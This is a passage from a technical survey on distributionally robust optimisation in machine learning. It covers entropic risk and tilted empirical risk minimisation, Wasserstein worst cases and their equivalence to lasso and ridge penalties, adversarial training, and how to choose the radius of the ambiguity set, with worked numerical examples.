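where c(Q) is the price of the distribution Q. For entropic risk, the price is KL(Q, P̂)/η. For a coherent functional, the price is zero inside U and infinite outside it. Failing the scaling condition need not be a defect. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, observe that convex functionals let risk grow faster than the size of a position, as it may for an insurer who could survive one flood but not ten.

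Minimising over η turns entropic risk into a coherent functional. The entropic value at risk, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, is

min_{η > 0} { ent(η) + log(1/α)/η }

By the formula for the ball, the entropic value at risk is the worst expected loss over a KL ball of radius log(1/α). It is always at least CVaR at the same α. CVaR caps the likelihood ratio at 1/α, so the ratio's average logarithm is at most log(1/α), and the ball contains every distribution that the cap allows. For B with α = 0.4, the value at risk is 0, CVaR is 4 and the entropic value at risk is 6.64.

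The entropic version can take much less computation when a loss is the sum of many independent parts, because the expectation of exp(ηℓ) is then the product of one expectation per part. A direct calculation of CVaR has to consider every combination of outcomes.

### Tilted empirical risk minimisation

Li and colleagues minimise entropic risk on the training data, under the name tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM), and they also allow η to be negative. For negative η the objective equals

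min_Q { E_Q[ℓ] + KL(Q, P̂)/|η| }

which replaces the adversary with a helper who looks for a favourable reweighting close to the data. At η = −0.1, the weight on the bad case of B falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the objective is 1.17. Negative values therefore suit contaminated data, and positive values a later shift.

Training uses ordinary gradient descent, with each case weighted in proportion to exp(ηℓᵢ). Positive η preserves convexity, but the objective becomes less smooth as η grows, which slows training. Sufficiently negative η makes the objective non-convex even when the losses are convex, so Li and colleagues start from η = 0 and lower it gradually. Their solvers took at most two to three times as long as ERM.

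Negative tilting was tested on a regression task in drug discovery, with some of the training targets replaced by random numbers. The table gives the root mean square error on clean test data. The Huber loss, a standard remedy for outliers, grows linearly instead of quadratically for large errors. The last row is ERM with the corrupted cases removed, which is possible only if the learner knows which cases are corrupted.

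| Method | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted | 80% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Huber loss | 1.16 | 1.78 | 4.74 |
| TERM, η = −2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| ERM on clean cases only | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

A method that works with 80 per cent corruption must rely on something other than a majority of good data. Here the clean targets followed a pattern and the corrupted ones were random. When Li and colleagues gave the outliers in synthetic data a pattern of their own, negative tilting fitted the outliers and had a high error on the clean cases, at both 40 and 80 per cent corruption.

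A positive η mostly improves the worst cases. On data from 23 vehicle sensors, applying η = 0.1 to each sensor's loss left average accuracy at 85.3 per cent but raised accuracy on the worst tenth of sensors from 42.1 to 70.7 per cent. An existing method designed for the same problem reached 70.4 per cent.

On an HIV-1 data set with one rare case for every four common ones, the benefit is less clear. ERM had an accuracy of 82.2 per cent on the rare class, TERM with η = 0.1 had 84.0, and both CVaR and the chi-square method of Duchi and Namkoong had 84.4, all with standard errors of about one point. Raising η to 50 increased TERM's accuracy on the rare class to 91.7 per cent but lowered its overall accuracy from 93.4 to 92.4. ERM with a different decision threshold achieved 91.6 per cent on the rare class and 91.7 overall, so most of that gain did not require a new objective.

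Li and colleagues used the same data to test rare cases and wrong labels together. They reduced the rare class to one case in twenty and shuffled 30 per cent of the labels. They then tilted on two levels, using η = −2 within each class to reduce the weight of suspect labels and η = 50 (0.1 when the ratio was 1:4) across the classes to raise the weight of the class with the larger loss. The figures are percentage accuracies on the rare class.

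| Method | Clean, 1:4 | Clean, 1:20 | Shuffled labels, 1:4 | Shuffled labels, 1:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.2 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 24.0 |
| CVaR | 84.4 | 62.1 | 65.1 | 25.2 |
| Chi-square DRO | 84.4 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 5.1 |
| Two-level TERM | 84.0 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 77.8 |

On clean data, chi-square DRO improves on ERM, by 12 points when the rare class is smallest. With shuffled labels it does worse than ERM because it gives extra weight to the mislabelled cases, and in the hardest setting it gets almost every rare case wrong. Two-level tilting avoids this but, unlike the other methods in the table, uses the class of each case to set the weights. A specialised method for noisy and imbalanced data reached 80.0 per cent in the last setting and also beat two-level tilting in an image task where the wrong labels came from similar classes.

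Tilting is sometimes used only as an aid to training, when the goal is still a low expected loss. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) studies this setting through the gap between a rule's expected loss and its tilted training loss. At a fixed η above zero, the gap does not vanish as the data grow, because the tilted training loss converges to the entropic risk, which exceeds the expected loss unless the loss is constant.

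### A taste for safety or distrust of the model

Two people can minimise entropic risk for different reasons. One trusts the nominal distribution but dislikes large losses, to a degree set by an exponential utility function. The other cares only about expected loss but distrusts the probabilities. By the duality, they assign the same number to every rule, so they make the same choices.

Hansen and Sargent developed the interpretation based on distrust. In their multiplier preferences, a decision maker has one model and ranks each action by the minimum, over all distributions, of expected utility plus a multiple of the KL divergence from the model. If utility is the negative of loss, this minimisation is the adversary's problem above, with multiplier 1/η. A decision maker with a large multiplier trusts the model, since departures from it are heavily penalised.

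In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini generalised this to variational preferences, in which the penalty on a distribution Q can be any suitable convex function c(Q). Their formula has the same structure as the representation of convex risk functionals. Its special cases include multiplier preferences and the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule, which applies no penalty to distributions in a set and rules out all others.

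Multiplier preferences start from one model, but a decision maker may have several and regard them all as approximations. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues address this case in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) by penalising each distribution according to how far it is from the nearest model in the set. With a KL penalty, the criterion reduces to the highest entropic risk under any of the models. Suppose one model gives the bad case a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.2. At η = 0.05, B has an entropic risk of 0.96 under the first and 1.88 under the second, so the criterion uses 1.88. The learner's doubt about which model is best is represented by the set, and η reflects how much the learner doubts all of them. As η falls to zero, only the doubt about which model is best remains, and the criterion becomes the highest expected loss over the models.

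An observer cannot tell whether someone's choices reflect dislike of risk or distrust of the model if every choice involves the same uncertain event, because the two explanations then predict identical behaviour. To distinguish them, the observer also needs to see choices involving a second source of uncertainty whose probabilities the person accepts.

Suppose a fair wheel with five equal sectors decides which of the five losses of B occurs, and take η = 0.1. Someone who dislikes large losses calculates 2.19 for B whether the probability of 1/5 comes from the wheel or from an estimate, and chooses A both times. Someone who only distrusts estimates has no reason to doubt the wheel, so they choose B when the wheel decides, with an expected loss of 1.6, and A when the probability is an estimate. If someone has both motives, their extra caution when the probability is an estimate measures their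 distrust. The test fails if the person suspects the wheel is rigged.

The distinction affects how to set η and how to judge the resulting method. If η represents a dislike of large losses, there is no reason to lower it as data accumulate, and the method should be judged by its entropic risk under the deployment distribution. If η represents distrust of the model, it should fall as evidence for the model grows, and the method should be judged by its ordinary expected loss in deployment.

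### Infinite risk under heavy tails

Entropic risk is finite only if E[exp(ηℓ)] is finite, which requires the probability of a large loss to fall at least exponentially with its size. Normally distributed losses meet this condition for every η. Sadana and colleagues consider an insurer whose losses follow a Gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 0.24. The expected loss is 2.4. The lowest premium the insurer will accept is the entropic risk, which is 2.74 at η = 1 and 3.27 at η = 2 but becomes infinite once η reaches 1/0.24 ≈ 4.17. For a lognormal loss, whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, entropic risk is infinite for every positive η even though the mean and variance are finite.

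This follows from the adversary's problem, in which raising the probability of a region from p to q incurs a penalty of roughly q log(q/p)/η. If p shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows, the gain from moving probability to ever larger losses exceeds the penalty, and the adversary can raise the objective without limit. The worst case over a KL ball of any positive radius around such a distribution is also infinite. For CVaR to be finite, the loss needs only a finite mean, while the worst case over a chi-square ball requires a finite variance.

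A learner who works with the empirical distribution will not notice the problem, because the entropic risk of a finite sample is always finite. As the sample grows, the estimate rises without converging.

### Sample estimates that are too low

Even when entropic risk is finite, its sample estimate is too low on average. The sample mean of exp(ηℓ) is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the expected logarithm of that mean is below the logarithm of its expectation.

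Suppose the true probability of the bad case is 0.2, so that the entropic risk of B at η = 0.5 is 4.92. Estimates from samples of five cases average 3.70. About a third of the samples contain no bad case and give an estimate of zero. Estimates of CVaR at α = 0.4 are also biased downward, but by less, averaging 3.74 against a true value of 4.

In the insurance example, the bias becomes severe as η increases. At η = 2, losses above 4.6 make up 0.8 per cent of cases but contribute 46 per cent of E[exp(ηℓ)]. A sample of 500 contains about four such losses. Estimating this expectation with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 190 cases at η = 1 and about 20 billion at η = 2. Sadana and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples for each setting and found that the more risk-averse insurers substantially underestimated the premium even with 500 observations.

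They estimate the bias by simulation and add it back. They fit a distribution to the N observed losses and calculate its entropic risk exactly. They then draw many samples of size N from it, calculate the entropic risk of each, and use the median shortfall from the exact value as the correction. The correction tends to zero as N grows if E[exp(tℓ)] is finite for t somewhat beyond 2η and the fitted distributions satisfy a similar condition.

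The result depends on the fitted distribution. Sadana and colleagues use a mixture of normal distributions because its entropic risk has an exact formula. Fitting the mixture by maximum likelihood, the standard method, still left the estimates too low in samples of 1,000 to 500,000, so they propose two other ways to fit it. The first divides the data into groups, calculates the entropic risk of each group, and adjusts the mixture until it reproduces the spread of these values. The second uses the largest loss in each group. In their simulations, the first method tracked the true bias closely, while the second overcorrected.

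The bias matters for decisions because it is larger for riskier options. In a test with η = 3, Sadana and colleagues compared three projects whose losses were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random quantity. With 10,000 observations, most existing estimators gave the third project the lowest estimated risk, whereas the corrected ones gave the lowest estimate to the first, which has the lowest true risk. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each observation against a fit to the others, overestimates the risk on average because of a few very large estimates, but its estimate was below the true risk in more than 75 per cent of 1,000 samples.

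They also tested the correction on an insurer that has five households as customers and sets coverage and premiums by minimising the worst-case entropic risk over an ambiguity set. Ordinary cross-validation gave radii for this set that were too small. With either version of the correction, the insurer's risk on a million new loss scenarios was close to that of a benchmark whose radius was chosen using those same scenarios.

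The experiment also shows how easily infinite risk can go unnoticed. Household losses follow a Gamma distribution with scale 0.45, so entropic risk is infinite once η reaches 1/0.45 ≈ 2.22. The five households have η values of 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9, so all but the first face infinite true risk when uninsured. In the simulation, the households use finite samples to decide what to pay, and the premiums rise as the samples grow. Sadana and colleagues attribute this rise to more accurate estimates of risk, but for those four households the estimates have no finite value to approach.

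## Worst cases over shifted data points, and norm penalties

An adversary with a Wasserstein budget can move data points, not just reweight them, for example by raising an input from 2.0 to 2.1. For many linear predictors, the worst-case loss is then the ordinary mean loss plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients.

The Wasserstein distance defined earlier averages the length of each journey. A more general version averages a power p ≥ 1 of that length:

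W_p(Q, P̂) = min over transport plans of (E[distance^p])^(1/p)

A larger p penalises long moves more heavily. With a radius δ of 1, the adversary can move one per cent of the mass by up to 100 units under W₁ but only up to 10 units under W₂. In the limit p = ∞, no mass can move further than δ.

### A price for each unit of distance

Suppose the adversary has no budget but pays γ times distance^p for each unit of mass moved. The adversary can then treat each observed case zᵢ separately, and looks for the destination z with the highest loss after the price:

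ℓ_γ(zᵢ) = max_z { ℓ(z) − γ × d(z, zᵢ)^p }

The worst expected loss over a ball of radius δ is

min_{γ ≥ 0} { γδ^p + (1/n) × [ℓ_γ(z₁) + … + ℓ_γ(zₙ)] }

The worst case cannot exceed this value. Mass that moves from zᵢ to z has a loss of at most ℓ_γ(zᵢ) + γ × d(z, zᵢ)^p. Averaging over the optimal transport plan bounds the expected loss by the expression in braces, because the average of d^p is at most δ^p inside the ball. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) gives the full result, which is that the smallest of these bounds equals the worst case under mild conditions on the loss.

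One of their examples has a single observation at 0, the loss max(0, z − 1) and p = 1. Suppose the adversary incurs a penalty of γ per unit of distance moved. If γ ≥ 1, moving the observation never raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the bound is γδ. If γ < 1, the loss minus the penalty grows without limit as the observation moves further to the right. The worst expected loss is therefore δ, but no distribution in the ball reaches it. The adversary can get arbitrarily close by moving a share 1/k of the mass a distance of δk, which gives an expected loss of δ − 1/k, and increasing k. For δ below 1, moving the whole observation by δ would leave the loss at zero, because the loss is zero up to z = 1.

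If cases above 2 are impossible, the worst expected loss falls to δ/2 for δ < 2. The adversary now moves a fraction δ/2 of the mass to 2, where the loss is 1.

### Lipschitz losses and the dual norm

The Lipschitz modulus Lip(ℓ) is the highest rate at which the loss changes per unit of distance between cases. Since mass moves by at most δ on average,

worst expected loss ≤ mean + δ × Lip(ℓ)

This bound holds for every p and for any restriction on the values the data may take. For p = 1, it is exact if the loss is convex in the data and the data may take any value. The adversary moves a tiny share of the probability mass very far in the steepest direction. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a ray, so the gain in loss per unit of distance approaches Lip(ℓ).

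Now let the rule be a linear predictor θ·x with loss L(θ·x − y), and suppose the adversary can move the inputs x but not the labels y. Moving x by one unit changes the prediction by at most

‖θ‖\* = max { θ·v : ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }

which is called the dual norm of θ. If L is convex and Lipschitz, and the inputs may take any value, then for p = 1

worst expected loss = mean + δ × Lip(L) × ‖θ‖\*

The same formula covers linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss or the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. Both losses have Lip(L) = 1, as does the absolute loss. The formula does not penalise an intercept, because moving the inputs does not change its contribution.

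The way the learner measures distance between inputs determines the penalty.

| Distance between two inputs | Penalty on θ |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Euclidean length of θ |
| Largest change in any coordinate | Sum of absolute coefficients |
| Sum of absolute changes | Largest absolute coefficient |

The second row gives the penalty of the lasso, a regression method that tends to set many coefficients exactly to zero. The adversary can change every coordinate by the full amount at once, so each coefficient adds to the worst-case loss.

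Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor had already linked the lasso and support vector machines to worst-case inputs. They perturbed the input vectors directly instead of using a set of probability distributions.

The penalty is only an upper bound in several common situations. Limits on the inputs can stop the adversary from moving points far enough, as in the example with no cases above 2. With p > 1, long moves may be penalised too heavily for the adversary to reach the steepest part of a logistic or hinge loss. In a deep network, the loss is not convex in the data, and its steepest point may be far from any observation. Kuhn and colleagues show that even computing the modulus is intractable for some convex losses.

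If data points with different labels are a finite distance apart, the adversary can also change labels, and the penalty must include the effect of the label on the loss. In classification, the adversary may then flip labels, and the problem no longer reduces to a norm penalty, though it often remains a convex programme.

### A line through three points

Take the data (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), the predictor θx and the absolute loss. For slopes between 0 and 1 the errors are 1 − θ, 2(1 − θ) and 3(1 − θ), with a mean of 2(1 − θ). If the adversary can move only the inputs, the objective is

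2(1 − θ) + δθ

It decreases with θ when δ < 2 and increases with θ when δ > 2. Slopes outside this range are never better, so the best slope stays at 1 until δ exceeds 2, then drops to 0.

The inputs are 2 units from zero on average, so with δ = 2 the adversary can move all of them to zero. Every slope then predicts zero and has a mean loss of 2. A slope of 0 has that loss whatever the adversary does, so no other slope has a lower worst-case loss when δ is 2 or more.

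The answer changes if the inputs must lie between 1 and 3. The best slope is then 0.5, even with an unlimited budget. For each label, the adversary picks whichever of x = 1 and x = 3 gives the larger loss, so the losses are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with a mean of 1.5. A learner using the penalty δθ with a large δ would choose a slope of 0 and have a mean loss of 2.

If the adversary can also move labels, and shifts are measured by the Euclidean distance between points (x, y), the penalty becomes δ√(1 + θ²), which rises more slowly with θ. The slope stays at 1 until δ exceeds 2.83 and then falls gradually. The adversary is stronger, but the learner shrinks the slope less, because part of the increase in loss now comes from moving labels, which no choice of slope can prevent.

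### Squared loss and the square-root lasso

The squared loss is not Lipschitz, and its worst case over a W₁ ball of radius δ is infinite for any nonzero θ. Moving a share 1/k of the mass by a distance δk stays within the ball, but raises the mean squared error by an amount that grows in proportion to k. A W₂ ball prevents this because it limits the mean squared distance that the mass moves.

With the labels fixed, moving an input by v changes the prediction error by at most ‖θ‖\* × ‖v‖. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares. The new root mean squared error is therefore at most √MSE + δ‖θ‖\*, where MSE is the mean squared error on the training data. The adversary reaches this limit by moving each case in proportion to its current error, in the direction that makes the error larger. If all errors are zero, moving every case by δ has the same effect. With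 unrestricted inputs,

worst expected loss = (√MSE + δ‖θ‖\*)²

Squaring does not change which θ is best, so the learner minimises √MSE + δ‖θ‖\*. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, this is the existing square-root lasso. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) proved the equivalence in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*. Their radius limits the average squared distance, so their penalty weight is the square root of the radius.

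The ordinary lasso minimises MSE plus a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If the square-root lasso solution with radius δ has root mean squared error s > 0, it also solves the ordinary lasso with weight 2δs. The ordinary lasso thus has the same interpretation, but with a radius that depends on how noisy the data are. If the labels are converted from metres to centimetres, both terms of the square-root lasso grow by a factor of 100, and the same δ gives the same predictions. In the ordinary lasso, the MSE grows by a factor of 10,000 but the penalty by only 100, so the learner has to adjust the weight.

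The root mean square argument also applies to fitting a distribution. Suppose a learner fits a normal distribution to data with sample standard deviation s and guards against all distributions within W₂ distance δ of the fit. In one dimension, the worst-case mean squared deviation from the sample mean is (s + δ)², so the robust estimate of the standard deviation is s + δ. In several dimensions, Kuhn and colleagues derive an estimate with positive variance in every direction, so its covariance matrix can be inverted even when there are more variables than observations.

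### Ridge regression when the moves must balance

Ridge regression penalises the squared length of θ instead of its length. Jiajin Li, Sirui Lin, Jose Blanchet and Viet Anh Nguyen showed in 2022 that this penalty corresponds to a martingale constraint on the adversary, which may spread the mass of an observation over several points as long as their average is the original input.

Let e be the current error of a case and v the move of a piece of its mass. The new squared error is

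(e − θ·v)² = e² − 2e × θ·v + (θ·v)²

The moves from each observation average to zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term averages at most δ²‖θ‖\*², and the adversary reaches this bound by splitting each observation equally between two opposite moves. With Euclidean distance, the worst expected loss is MSE + δ²‖θ‖², which is the ridge regression objective with weight δ². This adversary acts like measurement noise with zero mean, whereas the unconstrained one can also shift every input in a harmful direction.

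The table gives the best slope for the three points under different assumptions. The bounded and Euclidean rows use a W₁ ball.

| Loss and allowed changes | δ = 1 | δ = 2.5 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either loss, reweighting only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute, inputs move freely | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute, inputs stay between 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute, inputs and labels move (Euclidean) | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
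| Squared, inputs move freely (W₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared, balanced moves (W₂) | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

At δ = 1, the martingale constraint shrinks the slope even though it weakens the adversary. Without the constraint, lowering the slope leaves errors that the adversary can enlarge by moving inputs in the right direction. This cancels the benefit of a smaller slope until δ exceeds √(14/3) ≈ 2.16, the root mean square of the inputs. With the constraint, the adversary must balance its moves and cannot exploit those errors in the same way, so even a small reduction in the slope helps.

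Blanchet and colleagues also list dropout, which deletes random inputs or units during training, among the methods with a DRO interpretation. For dropout, the adversary perturbs the data by multiplying it by random factors.

### Small moves and the gradient penalty

For a general smooth loss, there is an approximation for small radii. Let gᵢ be the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the data at case i, so that moving the case by a small distance dᵢ raises its loss by at most about gᵢdᵢ. For p = 2, the mean square of the dᵢ is at most δ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average gain is at most δ times the root mean square of the gᵢ, and the adversary reaches this by making dᵢ proportional to gᵢ. For any p > 1, the same argument with Hölder's inequality gives

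worst expected loss = mean + δ × (E_P̂[g^q])^(1/q) + smaller terms, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The survey by Kuhn and colleagues proves this when the possible cases form a convex set, the gradient changes at a bounded rate, the loss grows no faster than distance^p for long moves, and certain averages of the gradient are finite. The result does not cover p = 1, where the adversary can move a tiny amount of probability mass so far that the gradient at the observed cases no longer matters.

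For the squared loss with fixed labels, g is 2|e| × ‖θ‖\*, and the penalty is 2δ × √MSE × ‖θ‖\*. The exact worst case contains this term plus δ²‖θ‖\*². At a slope of 1 in the three-point example, all errors are zero, so the gradient penalty is zero and the whole effect comes from the remaining term, δ². The survey also gives an upper bound that uses higher derivatives. For p = 2, the extra term in this bound is δ²/2 times the Lipschitz modulus of the gradient, and the bound is exact here.

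The variance penalty for small φ-divergence balls depends on how much the losses differ between cases, while the gradient penalty depends on how sharply the loss changes near each case. Rule A has no variance penalty, but its gradient penalty could be large if slightly changing the data would raise its loss.

The gradient penalty can also turn a convex problem into a non-convex one. For the three points and the squared loss, the penalised objective between slopes 0 and 1 is

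(14/3)(1 − θ)² + 4.32δ × θ(1 − θ)

which curves downwards once δ exceeds 1.08. The exact worst case stays convex in θ at every radius.

### Adversarial training

Small changes to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by searching near each training input for a change that raises the loss and training on the changed inputs. If every input may move by up to δ, the objective is the worst expected loss over a W_∞ ball with the labels fixed. For small δ, this is roughly the mean loss plus δ times the mean gradient norm.

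Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi developed a version in 2018 that fixes the price γ instead of the radius. With squared distances, the learner minimises the average of

ℓ_γ(zᵢ) = max_z { ℓ(z) − γ × ‖z − zᵢ‖² }

In each training step, the learner first shifts each case several times by small amounts to increase the expression in braces, then updates the network using the gradient of the loss at the shifted cases.

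Finding the worst shift of a data point is easy only if the penalty γ is large enough. For a linear predictor with one input and squared loss, the expression to maximise over the shift v is (e − θv)² − γv². It has a single peak if γ > θ² and is unbounded above if γ < θ². More generally, if the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes by at most H per unit of distance, any γ above H/2 gives a single peak. For every radius δ, the average of ℓ_γ plus γδ² is an upper bound on the worst expected loss within δ of the training data.

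A large penalty on moving data points also means that they move only a short distance. With a smaller penalty, the search may stop at a local maximum and return a value below the true worst case. Networks whose activation functions have kinks, such as the widely used rectified linear unit, do not satisfy the smoothness condition.

Researchers have also penalised gradients directly. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues cites the use of such penalties in adversarial training and in stabilising generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce realistic data and another to distinguish it from real data.

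### Moving and reweighting together

A deployment population may have both a different mix of cases and slightly different measurements. In 2023 Jose Blanchet, Daniel Kuhn, Jiajin Li and Bahar Taşkesen combined the two kinds of change by attaching a weight w to each case and treating it as another coordinate that the adversary can move. Every weight starts at 1, and the new weights must average 1. With a and b as the prices of moving and reweighting, changing case i costs

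a × w × d(z, zᵢ) + b × φ(w)

The adversary maximises the average of w × ℓ(z), subject to an average cost of at most δ. The set is a φ-divergence ball if a is infinite, because the adversary can then only reweight cases, and a Wasserstein ball if b is infinite, because it can then only move them.

With the KL function for φ, the worst expected loss is

min_{λ > 0} { λδ + λb × log E_P̂[exp(ℓ_{λa}/(λb))] }

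where ℓ_{λa} is the highest loss after paying λa per unit of distance. The second term is the entropic risk of these adjusted losses at η = 1/(λb). The adversary finds the best destination for each case and then tilts the weights towards the cases with the highest adjusted losses.

Suppose the losses of rules A and B are convex in the data and rise by at most 1 per unit of distance. With a = b = 1 and δ = 0.1, the worst expected loss is 2.1 for A and 3.16 for B. Reweighting cases doesn't increase A's expected loss, so the adversary uses its budget to move them. It only reweights cases against B, because moving them would add just 0.1 to the mean loss.

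### What a worst-case reading of a penalty establishes

The equivalence expresses the penalty weight in the units of the data. In the three-point example, δ = 2 is enough to erase the inputs, so a learner who expects errors of about 0.1 has reason to reject that value. The equivalence can also help to choose the weight, and the next section explains the formula that Blanchet and colleagues derive for the square-root lasso, which uses the sample size, the number of inputs and a confidence level.

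They compared this formula with cross-validation, which tries many weights and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data. In one comparison, the formula gave higher test error than cross-validation with 350 and 700 observations, although the intervals overlapped, and lower error with 3,500 and 10,000. They conclude that the methods perform similarly, and the formula needs only one fit. Both methods are meant to predict well for the population that produced the data, so the comparison does not test whether the penalty protects against a shift.

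The worst-case distribution may also not resemble any plausible shift. For the logistic loss and a W₁ ball, it involves moving a vanishing share of the cases towards infinity. Real shifts are often more orderly. Suppose a predictor with slope 1 has errors of +1 and −1 on two cases, and a miscalibrated instrument adds 0.5 to both inputs. One absolute error rises to 1.5 and the other falls to 0.5, so the mean stays at 1. The penalised objective with δ = 0.5 gives 1.5, which is the mean absolute error when each input moves by 0.5 in the direction that increases its error.

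Very different adversaries can lead to the same penalty. For the absolute loss with fixed labels and unrestricted inputs, balls of radius δ based on W₁, W₂ and W_∞ all add exactly δ‖θ‖\*. A learner therefore cannot infer from a norm penalty's success in practice which of these shifts occurred, or whether any did.

Some regularisers have no worst-case interpretation. A penalty on each nonzero coefficient, as in best-subset selection, makes the objective non-convex even when the loss is convex. The worst expected loss over a fixed set of distributions is convex whenever the loss is, so it cannot equal this objective.

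Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared parameters, can fail for another reason. In a tiny network that predicts u × v × x, the parameters (u, v) = (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give identical predictions on every input, so their worst expected losses are equal over any ambiguity set. However, the weight decay penalty is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second. The smallest penalty for a slope θ = uv is 2|θ|, so a learner who finds the best parameters ends up with the same slope as under a norm penalty. In this network, the worst-case interpretation therefore applies to the optimal predictor, but not to the objective at other parameter values.

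## How large the set of distributions should be

The radius of the ball of distributions can be too small or too large. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (Wang and Wang, 2022) describes this trade-off by treating the worst-case loss as an upper bound on the true expected loss. The bound may fail if the ball leaves out the true distribution. If the ball is very large, the worst-case loss is far above the true expected loss and the rule is too cautious.

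Rules A and B can illustrate both errors. With φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2, a ball of radius δ around the five observed cases lets the adversary raise the probability of the bad case from 0.2 to 0.2 + √(δ/3.125). Suppose the true probability is 0.3. With a radius of 0.005, the adversary can raise the probability only to 0.24, so the learner picks B. The worst-case expected loss over the ball is 1.92, but the true expected loss is 2.4. Suppose instead that the true probability is 0.22. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability to 0.38, so the learner picks A, which has a loss of 2 per case, although B's expected loss is 1.76.

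A radius of 0.01 also leads to A, which is the right choice if the true probability is 0.3, even though that ball includes probabilities only up to 0.257. A ball can therefore lead to the right decision without containing the true distribution, and some methods for setting the radius make use of this.

### Covering the data-generating distribution

The most direct method is to make the ball large enough to contain the data-generating distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. With at least that probability, the worst-case loss of every rule, including the one the learner chooses, is then an upper bound on its expected loss.

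ERM gives no such bound. If the bad case has probability 0.2, then over repeated samples of five, the lowest average loss in the sample has a mean of 1.18, but the expected loss of the rule ERM chooses has a mean of 1.71. A learner who picks the rule with the lowest estimated loss tends to pick one whose estimate is too low, which Kuhn and colleagues call the optimizer's curse.

When there are only a few kinds of case, the required radius shrinks quickly as the sample grows. For two kinds, a radius of 1.92/n gives 95 per cent coverage in large samples and matches the usual confidence interval for a probability. If larger samples keep the proportions of the original five cases, the learner picks A with up to 245 observations and B with 250 or more.

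Continuous distributions are harder to cover. A KL or chi-square ball around the empirical distribution never contains one, whatever its radius. A Wasserstein ball can, but the radius it needs shrinks slowly with the sample size n when each observation has many coordinates. For m coordinates, with m above 2 and tails that are not too heavy, Kuhn and colleagues give a W₁ radius of order n^(−1/m). Each observation has to represent a region with about 1/n of the probability, and the width of such a region is roughly the m-th root of its volume. Halving the radius takes 2^m times as much data, about a thousand times as much for ten coordinates. No other distribution on n points approaches the true distribution at a faster rate.

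### Covering the best decision

Blanchet and colleagues describe a less demanding condition, under which the ball only has to contain some distribution with the same best decision as the data-generating distribution. The learner sets the radius to a high quantile of the distance from the data to the nearest such distribution.

Estimating a mean under squared error shows why this helps. The best decision is the mean μ, so the ball needs to contain only one distribution with mean μ. Shifting every observation by the difference between μ and the sample mean gives the nearest such distribution, and its distance from the data is the length of that shift. The radius is therefore the sampling error of the mean, which is of order 1/√n. With ten independent coordinates of variance 1, the 95 per cent radius is 0.135 for a thousand observations and 0.0043 for a million. By comparison, n^(−1/10), leaving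 out constants, is 0.50 and 0.25 at the same sample sizes.

The formula for the square-root lasso, which the previous section compared with cross-validation, comes from the same argument. Coefficients minimise the mean squared error when the average product of the error and each input is zero. At the true coefficients this holds for the population, but the sample averages differ from zero by about 1/√n. The radius measures how far the inputs must move to make these averages zero. For standardised inputs and normally distributed errors, it is a constant times z/√n, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.05/(2m) and m is the number of inputs. Increasing the number of inputs from 10 to 1,000 raises z from 2.81 to 4.06, so the radius grows by about 45 per cent.

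This method guarantees a confidence region for the best decision. It does not necessarily give an upper bound on the expected loss, although Kuhn and colleagues report that a W₁ radius of order √(log m/n) still gives a similar bound when the data have a density and the losses depend smoothly on the rule's parameters. Neither guarantee implies that the robust rule is better than ERM.

An MMD ball needs a radius of only order 1/√n to contain the data-generating distribution, whatever the dimension. However, the resulting bound is useful only if the loss of the best rule belongs to the class of smooth functions that the kernel defines.

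### Cross-validation and judgement about shift

Cross-validation chooses the radius to give a low expected loss, so it tends to avoid needless caution, but it gives no upper bound on that loss. The held-out cases also come from the old population. If the bad case has probability 0.2 in the data and 0.3 in deployment, cross-validation on a large sample leads to B, the wrong rule for deployment. The learner can correct this only with validation cases that resemble deployment, such as those Duchi and Namkoong had in their simulation of an unseen group.

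The coverage methods have the same limitation, because they measure the distance between a sample and its source, not how far the population will move later. Blanchet and colleagues conclude that preparing for a shift is not a purely statistical problem, because both the size and the shape of the set depend on what changes the decision maker expects and how much risk they accept. At a fixed radius, more data bring the learned rule closer to the best rule for a ball of that size around the data-generating distribution, but do not show whether that size is right.

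Experts can still supply useful information, such as the size of the smallest group that the rule must serve, which determines the radius of a chi-square ball. In a portfolio problem that Blanchet and colleagues describe, the information comes from option prices, which reveal how much investors expect an asset's price to vary. Moving a return counts less toward the limit on the adversary in periods when this expected volatility is high. At twice the average volatility, each unit of squared distance counts half as much, so the adversary can move a return 1.4 times as far within the same limit. If the learner has a few cases from the deployment population, it can also restrict the set to distributions that are close to both the old sample and the new one.

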